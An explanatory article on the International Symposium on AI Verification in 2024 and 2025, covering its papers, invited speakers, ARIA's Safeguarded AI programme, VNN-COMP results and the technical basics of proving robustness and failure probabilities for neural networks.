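# The Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) in 2024 and 2025: programs, invited talks and themes

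## What the two symposia were and who spoke

The International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) is a two-day research meeting about mathematical proof for artificial intelligence systems. It runs alongside the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV), where researchers present software that proves programs and hardware correct. SAIV met in Montreal on July 22 and 23, 2024, and in Zagreb on July 21 and 22, 2025. Some attendees come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove properties of programs, and others come from AI, where most systems now learn their behavior from data instead of being programmed line by line.

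### Verification, specification, soundness, completeness

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given set. The precise statement of the property is called the specification. A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another, so its specification often consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the theorem to prove is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. If f steers a drone, X might contain every combination of speed and altitude within certain limits, and Y every command that keeps the nose from pitching too far. A verifier is a program that takes f, X and Y and searches for a proof or a counterexample, which is an x in X whose output falls outside Y.

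Testing runs the system on chosen inputs from X. It cannot replace proof because X is usually far too large to test completely, and the system may fail on an input nobody tried. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image can take only three values, there are already more than 10^374 possible images.

A verifier is sound if every "proved" it returns is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" never returns a false "proved". For example, if a system computes x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1, its output never exceeds 1/4. A crude verifier that uses only the fact that both factors lie between 0 and 1 can prove that the output never exceeds 1. It has to return "unknown" for the claim that the output never exceeds 1/2, which is also true, so it is sound but incomplete.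 A complete verifier would eventually prove that claim, perhaps by cutting the interval into shorter pieces and bounding each separately, but this would take more computing time.

In practice, these tools can do less than the definitions might suggest. Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, wrote that a decade of work had produced algorithms that can verify "first-order, linear specifications about small-to-medium-sized neural networks". Linear means that the sets X and Y are described by inequalities such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 5. First-order means, roughly, that the specification ranges over individual inputs and outputs rather than whole functions. No short list of such inequalities can define the set of photographs that contain a pedestrian, so a specification for an image classifier has to use a set that is easier to describe,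 such as all slight alterations of one photograph. Daggitt added that deployment had proved harder than expected, because proving something about the whole system around a network requires combining the network verifier with other reasoning tools.

### From two workshops to one symposium

The organizers formed SAIV by merging two workshops, FoMLAS and WOLVERINE, according to SAIV's *CfP* (2025), the call for papers for the Zagreb symposium. FoMLAS, short for Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems, was a one-day workshop at CAV in July 2019.

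Because of this ancestry, SAIV meetings are numbered in two ways. The 2024 call for papers included the workshop years and announced the "7th" symposium on AI verification, while the Montreal proceedings are titled "First International Symposium" because their numbering covers only meetings under the new name. Likewise, the Zagreb meeting is the 8th in its preface and the Second on its cover. At one meeting a year, the series would have started in 2018, and Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in *Preface*, the opening page of the Zagreb proceedings, wrote of an "8-year legacy" as of 2025. When Katz (2024), in *Call for Papers*, announced the Montreal meeting in March, he promised informal proceedings online and a formal volume only "if there is sufficient interest". Springer later published the formal volume in its Lecture Notes in Computer Science series.

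The organizers divided the scope of both meetings into "formal methods for AI" and "AI for formal methods". Formal methods for AI covers the verification of AI systems, including specifications for systems with learned components, analysis and testing of such systems, statistical methods, and explanations of a network's output that have some formal backing. AI for formal methods covers work in which a learned system helps with the proving. It may guess an intermediate fact that a proof needs, produce a controller to meet a specification, or search for inputs that break a property, which the field calls falsification. A network that controls a vehicle has to be right, but one that only suggests proof steps can often be wrong, provided that a sound checker examines every suggestion.

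For Zagreb the chairs, Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina, added three topics to the 2024 list: neuro-symbolic reasoning, which combines networks with logical rules; data-driven verification, which draws conclusions about a system from observations of it; and "differentiable proof certificates", functions that serve as evidence for a proof and that a computer can find with the gradient methods used to train networks. In 2024 researchers could submit original papers, extended abstracts on work in progress, and "presentation-only" papers, meaning work recently published or submitted elsewhere that the audience might have missed. In 2025 they could also submit benchmarks and case studies, which covered practical evaluations, real applications, or lessons from verifying and deploying safety-critical AI. The new category makes sense given Daggitt's remark about deployment. A method can work on a standard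 test network and still fail to fit any real machine, and researchers have little reason to write that up if a conference accepts only new theorems and algorithms.

### The papers

For 2025, Giacobbe and Lukina reported 28 submissions of original papers, extended abstracts and case studies. Three program committee members reviewed each one in a single-blind process, in which reviewers know who the authors are but authors don't know who the reviewers are. The committee accepted 13, or 46 percent: eight regular papers, one case study and four extended abstracts. The volume also has four contributions from entrants in VNN-COMP, the annual competition between neural network verifiers. The meeting had more than 20 posters, some on unpublished work.

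The Montreal volume was smaller. Its entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024*, lists nine papers over 187 pages. Neither that entry nor the call for papers gives the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate cannot be compared with Zagreb's.

| Montreal 2024: paper | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Chronosymbolic Learning* | Luo, Si | Solving the logical formulas (constrained Horn clauses) to which many program proofs reduce |
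| *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* | Zhao, Yu, Dzieciolowski, Bui | Errors in a popular way of crediting a model's output to its inputs |
| *Concept-Based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* | Mangal, Narodytska, Gopinath, Hu, Roy, Jha, Pasareanu | Statements about image networks in terms of human concepts |
| *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* | Huang, Yang, H. Wu, Daukantas, M. Wu, Jia, Barrett | Agreement between a network and its lower-precision copy |
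| *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* | ArjomandBigdeli, Mata, Bak | Machines under the control of a network |
| *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* | Bosman, Münz, Hoos, van Rijn | Differences in robustness between the classes a network recognizes |
| *Clover: Closed-Loop Verifiable Code Generation* | Sun, Sheng, Padon, Barrett | Correctness of code from language models |
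| *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* | Nawas, Tao, Thakur | Changing a large image model so that specified errors provably disappear |
| *Iterative Counter-Example Guided Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* | Hanumanthaiah, Basu | Robustness of a single network |

Four of the nine papers have a program chair or committee member as an author, which suggests that the field is small.

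Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *AI Verification*, the Zagreb volume, arranged its contents by category:

| Zagreb 2025: paper | Category | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems* | Regular | Building a proof about an autonomous system out of separate scenarios |
| *Robustness Margin* | Regular | A new measure of a network's robustness |
| *GRENA* | Regular | Graphics processors as an aid to tightening loose bounds |
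| *ClassInvGen* | Regular | Language models that propose conditions a piece of software must always satisfy |
| *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* | Regular | A bound on the gap between a layered network and its continuous-time counterpart |
| *Probabilistic verification of neural networks with sampling-based Probability Box propagation* | Regular | Probabilities of failure when the input distribution is itself uncertain |
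| *How to Verify Generalization Capability of a Neural Network with Formal Methods* | Regular | Behavior on inputs outside the training data |
| *Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* | Regular | Errors that arise when a network computes on encrypted data |
| *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* | Case study | A network that controls a gliding drone |
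| *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* | Extended abstract | Verifiers that emit a proof for others to check |
| *On the Complexity of Formal Reasoning in State Space Models* | Extended abstract | How hard verification is, in principle, for one family of sequence models |
| *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* | Extended abstract | Logics that turn a specification into a training objective, in a proof assistant |
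| *CTRAIN* | Extended abstract | A software library for training networks with certifiable robustness |

The four competition contributions describe the tools NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox.

Judging by subject, two of the nine Montreal papers (*Chronosymbolic Learning* and *Clover*) and one of the 13 Zagreb papers (*ClassInvGen*) are about AI for formal methods. Although the calls for papers put the two areas side by side, the published papers are overwhelmingly about proving properties of neural networks. The proceedings leave out presentation-only papers and posters, so the balance of topics at the events may have been different.

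### The invited talks

The six invited speakers in Zagreb were Nora Ammann of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research; Luca Arnaboldi of the University of Birmingham; Andreea Costea of TU Delft; Eleonora Giunchiglia of Imperial College London; Guillermo Perez of the University of Antwerp; and Masaki Waga of Kyoto University. Round-table discussions followed the talks. Giacobbe and Lukina gave the speakers' names and affiliations but no talk titles, and no published abstract for any of the talks has turned up.

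Other work indicates a field for three of the six. A 2024 Kyoto University biography describes Waga's research as formal methods for cyber-physical and AI systems, including runtime verification, which checks a system against its specification while it runs. Giunchiglia spoke on verification at another 2025 meeting, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). Her title in its *Frontiers in AI* program begins "A Posteriori Verification or A Priori", which contrasts checking a network after training with verifying it beforehand. There is no record of whether she or Waga discussed these subjects in Zagreb.

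Ammann's position is much better documented. She worked on Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research program at ARIA, and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that named the wider family of approaches. Two of her co-authors, Alessandro Abate and Clark Barrett, sat on SAIV's 2024 program committee, so her ideas were already familiar to some of its organizers. Her abstract *Safeguarded AI*, written for a different seminar, outlines the argument. Developers use a powerful general-purpose AI to build a separate system for one domain, such as balancing a power grid, planning a supply chain or designing a clinical trial. Three elements support the guarantee: a world model, which describes the relevant part of the world mathematically; a formal safety specification stated in terms of that model; and compositional verification, which proves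 properties of the parts and combines them into a proof about the whole. The guarantee is meant to be quantitative, for example a ceiling on the probability of a blackout. Ammann called the restriction to one domain at a time "strategic narrowness" and argued that it may be the way to get transformative AI safely.

David Dalrymple, who directed the program in early 2025, explained the motive on an ARIA page: "When stakes are high, promising test results aren't enough". This is the usual argument for proof over testing, applied on a far larger scale than most SAIV papers attempt. The typical paper takes a network and a specification as given and checks whether the network satisfies the specification. Ammann's plan also requires someone to write a faithful model of a power grid, and the proof applies only to that model. Even a flawless proof won't cover a way that electrical transformers fail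 if the model omits it.

That gap is one obvious target for critics. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that he likes formal verification and favors a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers "substantially over-claim". He considered three reasons people give for promoting it and found none sufficient. A co-author of the position paper responded to his talk and to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calling them the two most substantive critiques on record. Both sides accept that proofs about software can be valuable, but they disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI a proof can address. SAIV's proceedings don't settle that, since the papers there deal with much smaller systems.

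ARIA has since changed the plan. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan was originally to show that guaranteed, domain-specific applications could provide the benefits of AI at much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that high-risk, general-purpose AI might never become openly available. ARIA now regards that assumption as false, because frontier models advanced faster than the program had projected. It dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems, stopped investing in its own specialized AI systems, and shifted the effort to an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software. A revised thesis followed in May 2026, with cybersecurity as the main application and £22 million for eight projects in that area. Ammann is now the program's director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. In SAIV's terms, the program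 has moved a good way from formal methods for AI toward AI for formal methods. "Strategic narrowness" is a weaker safety argument once anyone can use the general system, while the case for easily produced machine-written proofs gets stronger as AI writes more of the world's code.

There is no comparable list of speakers for Montreal. Neither version of the 2024 call names an invited speaker, and the proceedings' table of contents lists no invited talk. There is no record of a SAIV tutorial in either year. In CAV's *Workshops*, the schedule for the days before the 2025 conference, SAIV is the only event with a room on both days, but its entry gives only the room and the organizers.

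### Lisbon, 2026

The symposium met again in Lisbon on July 24 and 25, 2026, alongside the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), which brings together several logic and verification conferences. In SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026), the chairs, Guy Avni and Christian Schilling, announced a keynote by Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT and invited talks by Lars Lindemann, Sara Magliacane, Lenka Tětková and Đorđe Žikelić. Tětková listed her talk as "Latent space navigation – interpretation, probing and steering". Its topic, reading and altering a network's internal representations, is only loosely related to strict proof.

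The Lisbon volume has 17 full papers and four competition contributions from 34 submissions, according to the description of *AI Verification* at Schweitzer Online. The 17 full papers are nearly double the nine regular and case-study papers from Zagreb a year earlier. Zagreb's total of 13 also included four extended abstracts, a category the 2026 call no longer offered. Some of the increase may come from a new track for papers based on submissions to CAV and three other FLoC conferences.

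## Robustness of a network and agreement between networks

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually try to prove that no small change to an image can change its classification. Neural networks often lack this property. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

### Local robustness, bound propagation and refinement

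A classifier with m classes computes m scores, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose it assigns an input x₀ to class c. It is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ means the largest change to any single input number, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε at the same time. In terms of the general definition, X is a small box around x₀ and Y contains the outputs for which the predicted class is c.

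To prove this, a verifier needs a lower bound on f_c − f_j that holds over the whole box. Bound propagation computes such a bound layer by layer, at each step finding a range that contains every value the network can take there. Most networks in this field use the function ReLU(z), which is the larger of z and 0. For example, the tiny network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is always positive for x between −1 and 1, because y equals 1.5 − |x| and never falls below 0.5. Interval arithmetic can't prove that y is positive. It bounds each ReLU term between 0 and 1, which only puts y between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are too loose because they ignore that whenever one ReLU term is positive, the other is 0, so the two can't both be 1.

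Refinement tightens bounds like these, in this case by splitting the problem at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half gives the same range by symmetry, so y is always positive. Branch and bound computes bounds, splits whatever is still undecided, and repeats. A verifier can split the input range, as here, or split on whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive or negative. With k undecided ReLUs, it may have to check as many as 2^k cases, which is why large networks take so much computation to verify.

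Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Linear bound propagation stores each bound as a linear function of the input instead of a plain number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1 for every x, so y is at least 0.5, with no splitting needed. In a real network, the x terms rarely cancel this completely, so the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

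A verifier can also use a failed proof to find where to refine its bounds. If the bounds allow a violation at some point, the verifier can run the network there. Either the point is a real counterexample, or the bounds near it are too loose and need tightening. Hanumanthaiah and Basu's Montreal paper applied this kind of counterexample guidance to robustness.

Bound propagation consists largely of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presented GPUPoly, a verifier that could prove the robustness of a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. Refinement is harder to move to GPUs because several tools use general-purpose linear programming solvers for part of it. The Zagreb paper *GRENA* addressed this step.

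Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training objective includes the computed bounds as well as the network's actual outputs. This takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, as Bosman, Berger and colleagues noted in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. *CTRAIN* (2025) is a software library for certified training.

Differentiable logics extend the idea to other specifications by turning a logical statement into a number that training can reduce. The condition y ≥ 1 can become the penalty max(0, 1 − y), which is zero exactly when the condition holds. *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (2025) dealt with the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists" in such logics, using Rocq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Quantifiers matter because robustness is a statement about every x in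 a box, while a training step can use only some of them.

### How much change a network can withstand

A yes-or-no verdict depends on the ε chosen beforehand. The tiny network above keeps y positive for every x within 1 of zero, but proving this doesn't show that the property holds almost as far as 1.5. This limit, called the critical ε of an input, is the largest perturbation up to which the classification provably stays correct.

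In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, from the Montreal volume, Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the distributions of critical values for many images. They used three networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and drew 100 images of each digit from the training data and another 100 from the test data. After removing misclassified images, they estimated each critical ε by binary search in steps of 0.002. They ran two queries at once, at different radii, and gave each up to an hour. A proof at the larger radius also holds at the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller radius also holds at the larger, so one answer often made the other query unnecessary. About 2 percent of instances ran out of time or memory.

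The results show that comparing networks at a single ε can be misleading. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to ε. At ε = 0.012, mnist-net scored 94.8 percent and mnist_relu_4_1024 scored 93.9 percent, but at ε = 0.04, mnist-net scored only 40.4 percent and mnist_relu_4_1024 scored 71.9 percent.

Robustness also differed between digits. Statistical tests found significant differences between many pairs of digits within one network, and between networks for the same digit. One network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on another. The paper describes the differences between digits as a hidden bias that can exist even when accuracy is balanced across classes. The evidence comes mainly from mnist-net, which recognized between 97 and 99 percent of the test images of every digit. Accuracy in mnist_relu_4_1024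 was uneven, at 83 percent for the digit 8 and almost 100 percent for the digit 1.

In the same study, Bosman and colleagues measured how much each image of a 9 had to change to be misclassified as a particular other digit. This amount often depended strongly on the target digit. They gave traffic signs as an example of why this matters, since mistaking a 130 km/h limit for a stop sign is far worse than mistaking it for a 120 km/h limit. Their results so far cover only digits.

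In their larger study of 12 MNIST networks, they looked for regularities in the critical values. For 11 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, which suggests that they carry over to new images of the same kind. An image that was easy to perturb for one network was usually easy to perturb for the others. Training on adversarial examples generally improved robustness, but most of the resulting distributions were no longer log-normal. For some networks trained on color photographs or traffic signs, complete verification took so much computation that the distributions were imprecise. Bosman and colleagues pointed out that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

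### Agreement between two networks

Developers often store a network's weights at lower precision so that it runs faster and uses less memory. This is called quantization, and it changes the function slightly. Let f be the original and g the copy. They are δ-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖∞ ≤ δ for every x in X,

so that no output differs by more than δ.

Bounding each network separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose rounding changes one weight in the tiny network, so that the copy computes y′ = 1.5 − 0.9·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Interval bounds place y between −0.5 and 1.5 and y′ between −0.4 and 1.5, which allows a gap of up to 2. Subtracting the formulas first gives y′ − y = 0.1·ReLU(x), so the true gap is at most 0.1. A verifier therefore has to analyze the two networks together, which is a larger problem than verifying either one.

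In the Montreal paper *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues spread this work over many processors. Verification suits parallel computing because the cases in a split are independent. The property holds once every case has a proof, and the search can stop at the first counterexample.

δ-equivalence is different from robustness. A network and an exact duplicate of it are δ-equivalent with δ = 0, and a change to the same pixel may fool both. But agreement can transfer a robustness proof. If class c leads every other class by more than 2δ in the original throughout a box, it also wins throughout that box in the copy, since each score moves by at most δ.

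*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (2025) addressed the related problem of certifying how far a network's encrypted result can be from its ordinary one. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but it introduces errors, partly because common schemes have to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, made comparisons like these awkward. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 1.0 could not express properties involving several networks. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can declare more than one network.

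### VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on common problems every year since 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances with at most six hours of total running time. Teams choose between cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes.

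The correct answer to an instance is usually unknown, so when tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, an incorrect "proved" result can go unnoticed.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) covers eight teams, 12 regular benchmarks and eight extended ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew. The table gives regular-track results, with the 2024 scores corrected for a formatting problem.

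| Tool | 2024 score (maximum 1,200) | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | Wrong answers in 2025, exact check | Wrong answers in 2025, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,200.0 | 1,566.9 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,113.1 | 1,430.2 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,000.8 | 1,228.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Marabou | 751.0 | not entered | – | – |
| nnenum | 572.5 | 740.3 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 530.0 | 796.4 | 0 | 19 |
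| CORA | 439.5 | 987.2 | 2 | 20 |
| NeVer2 | 262.3 | not entered | – | – |
| SobolBox | not entered | 593.3 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both years. In 2024 it came first or tied for first on every regular benchmark. It won again in 2026, ahead of a newcomer called Vibecheck.

The largest network in either year was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2024 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, taking from about 17 seconds to 18 minutes for each. The properties covered changes to as little as a single pixel and as much as all 150,528 input values. But smaller networks are not always easier to verify. Another benchmark used two vision transformers, the image version of the architecture behind language models, with at most 76,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN settled only 84 of its 200 instances,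 and the next best tool settled 11. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the easy cases, but they had also simplified the transformers to make verification easier.

Four entrants described their tools in short papers in the Zagreb volume:

- **NeuralSAT** borrows from programs that solve logical formulas. When a combination of ReLU cases leads to a contradiction, it records the reason and avoids repeating the mistake.
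- **PyRAT** propagates zonotopes, regions that keep track of how different values depend on each other, and allows for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.
- **NNV** looks for a counterexample by simulation and then computes the set of possible outputs with increasing precision. For large networks it also has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.
- **SobolBox** samples inputs spread evenly over X and searches locally for the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation it can answer "proved", but its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

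That last design explains most of the wrong answers in 2025. At first, the organizers accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran it on their own machine. Because rounding differs between machines, some counterexamples fell just short. When the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, more counterexamples counted as valid, and 382 more "proved" answers from SobolBox counted as wrong. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but can no longer make another tool's proof count as wrong.

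The original 2024 count had 403 wrong answers for Marabou, 281 for NeuralSAT and 101 for CORA, but it included missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT and CORA had found correct answers but reported them in the wrong format. After the correction, NeuralSAT rose from last place to second. All but one of Marabou's penalties came from a single benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team also found a real soundness problem in Marabou on the vision transformers. An outside optimization program Marabou used could report that no counterexample existed when one should have existed.

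Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports only "proved" gives the user nothing to check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addressed verifiers that output a proof for a separate program to check, so that users need to trust only the checker. Kaulen and colleagues named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. In the meantime, organizers can test verifiers on problems with known answers. The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, in which every instance has a counterexample that is hard to find, so a verifier that reports "proved" almost certainly has a bug.

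### Beyond small perturbations

Tiny worst-case changes to pixels may be a poor stand-in for real failures. A car's camera has to cope with glare, fog and unfamiliar angles, and a proof about changes of 1/255 per pixel covers none of them. Some benchmark designers shared this concern, and they mainly responded by keeping the verification methods and changing the set of inputs.

ACAS Xu, one of the oldest benchmarks, does this with ranges of flight conditions. Its 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and its ten properties specify what the advice must or must not be in certain situations. Early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2024, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of the 186 instances and found counterexamples to the other 47.

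The Marabou team's benchmark on real-world distribution shifts puts a second network, trained to produce sheared versions of an image, in front of a digit classifier. The verifier has to prove that the classifier recognizes every version within a certain range. Three tools settled 71 of the 72 instances in 2024. The proof covers only distortions that the second network can produce.

MetaRoom replaces pixel noise with camera movements in an indoor scene. In 2024, α,β-CROWN settled 98 of MetaRoom's 100 instances, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use, so the objection still applies here.

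For text, the safeNLP benchmark starts from sentences in which users ask whether a chatbot is human or ask for medical advice. Its designers rewrote each sentence in ways meant to preserve the meaning, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier has to show that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances in 2024, and 659 of them (61 percent) had counterexamples, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist this kind of failure. However, each counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any actual sentence.

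## Probability of failure and safety of controlled machines

One counterexample refutes a robustness claim, even if that input would almost never occur in practice, so engineers often want to know how likely a failure is. If the network controls a machine, they also need to know where the machine will end up, which depends on its physics as well as on the network.

### Three claims about failure

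An engineer could make three different claims about a network:

- No input in the set X makes it fail.
- It fails with probability at most p if its inputs follow a stated distribution.
- It did not fail on any of n samples.

The tools in VNN-COMP mostly try to prove the first claim. The second is a probabilistic guarantee, and the third is a test result. If a network fails on 1 percent of inputs, the chance that 300 independent samples all pass is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. So 300 samples without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n samples without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million samples. The samples also have to come from the distribution that the network will face in use.

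*SAVER* (2024) presents a toolbox that uses samples in this way. The user picks a confidence level, and the toolbox assesses whether the network's output is likely enough to fall within a given set. If it isn't, the toolbox works out how far to expand the set.

A verifier can prove the second claim with branch and bound. Take the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) again, suppose x is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and count a negative y as a failure. The bounds show that y is positive for x between −1 and 1, which accounts for half the probability. The rest is undecided, so the failure probability is between 0 and 50 percent. Splitting the undecided pieces at −1.5 and 1.5 shows that the inner parts are safe and the outer parts fail, so the failure probability is exactly 25 percent. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius,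 Leue and Sutter (2025) presented an algorithm that refines lower and upper bounds on output probabilities, and found it significantly faster than earlier probabilistic verifiers.

Some methods combine proof with sampling. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to estimate the ranges of values inside a network, which tightens the bounds on its output. This improved robustness certificates by up to 3.31 times over related work, but it made soundness probabilistic, so a property the verifier reports as proved has some chance of being false.

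### When the input distribution is uncertain

All these probabilities depend on an input distribution, which engineers rarely know exactly. A probability box, or p-box, lets them state what they do know. The cumulative distribution F(v) of a quantity is the probability that the quantity is at most v. A p-box is a lower bound L and an upper bound U on this function, and it stands for every distribution with

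L(v) ≤ F(v) ≤ U(v) for every v.

*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) gives the example of a normal distribution whose mean and variance lie within known ranges. If a sensor's error follows such a distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, the probability of a negative error is between about 46 and 54 percent.

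The method represents the p-box as a collection of sets, each assigned a share of the probability, and bounds the network's possible outputs for each set. If the shares of the sets that might lead to an unsafe output add up to 2 percent, the network fails with probability at most 2 percent. This limit holds for every distribution in the p-box, but it may be far too high because bound propagation overestimates the range of possible outputs.

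In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, the Zagreb paper on this subject, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) propagated samples instead of sets. They found a way to sample from a probability box without losing information, then ran the samples through the network. The samples form a covering, meaning that every possible input is close to at least one of them. Because a ReLU network's output can change only at a limited rate, inputs near a sample give similar outputs. They proved that a dense enough covering represents the output uncertainty accurately, and they gave bounds on the error. The sampled result is an estimate, and the user must widen it by the proved error to get a guarantee.

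They tested this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. It worked as a standalone verifier and gave a partial check on how pessimistic the set-based method is. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a grid with 20 points per input has 3.2 million points. No computer could run the equivalent grid for even a small image.

A p-box for each input does not specify how the inputs depend on each other. In a 2024 project outline, LIX, the computer science laboratory at École Polytechnique, listed independent inputs as an assumption of the set-based method. This assumption can matter because two sensors that each fail 1 percent of the time fail together 0.01 percent of the time if they are independent, but up to 1 percent of the time if they share a power supply. LIX proposed handling dependence with copulas, functions that describe how variables vary together. *Propagation of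 Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) took up that idea and allowed the copula itself to be uncertain.

### Generalization without a distribution

Another option is to prove a property for every input, so that the input distribution no longer matters. *How to Verify Generalization Capability of a Neural Network with Formal Methods*, from the Zagreb volume, uses generalization to mean performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Its first author, Arthur Clavière of the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, described the method in a talk, *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025). The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point of each region. Where the proof fails, the method samples or generates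 new data and divides the region further. Collins Aerospace demonstrated this on a network that performs an avionics function.

Proving a bound on a network's error between data points requires some knowledge of the true function there. Suppose the true function never changes by more than 2 per unit of input, and the data points are 0.1 apart. Every input is then within 0.05 of a data point, and its true value is within 0.1 of the value at that data point. If a verifier shows that the network's output also stays within 0.2 of the value at that data point, the error can't exceed 0.3. Closer data points would give a tighter bound.

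The weakest premise is the assumed limit on how fast the true function changes. Such a limit may be reasonable for a function that engineers already understand, such as a physical calculation that a network approximates to save time, but nobody can state one for recognizing pedestrians in photographs. Clavière restricted the method to functions with few inputs and a well-defined, bounded input space.

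Statistical generalization bounds apply more widely, but they hold only with a certain confidence and limit only the average error under a distribution. Proofs can improve these bounds too. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) showed in theory that the improvement depends on how much of the input probability lies in verified regions, and left the practical side to future work.

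### From a controller to a machine

A closed-loop system consists of a controller and the machine it steers, analysed together because each affects the other. The controller repeatedly reads the machine's state and issues a command that changes that state.

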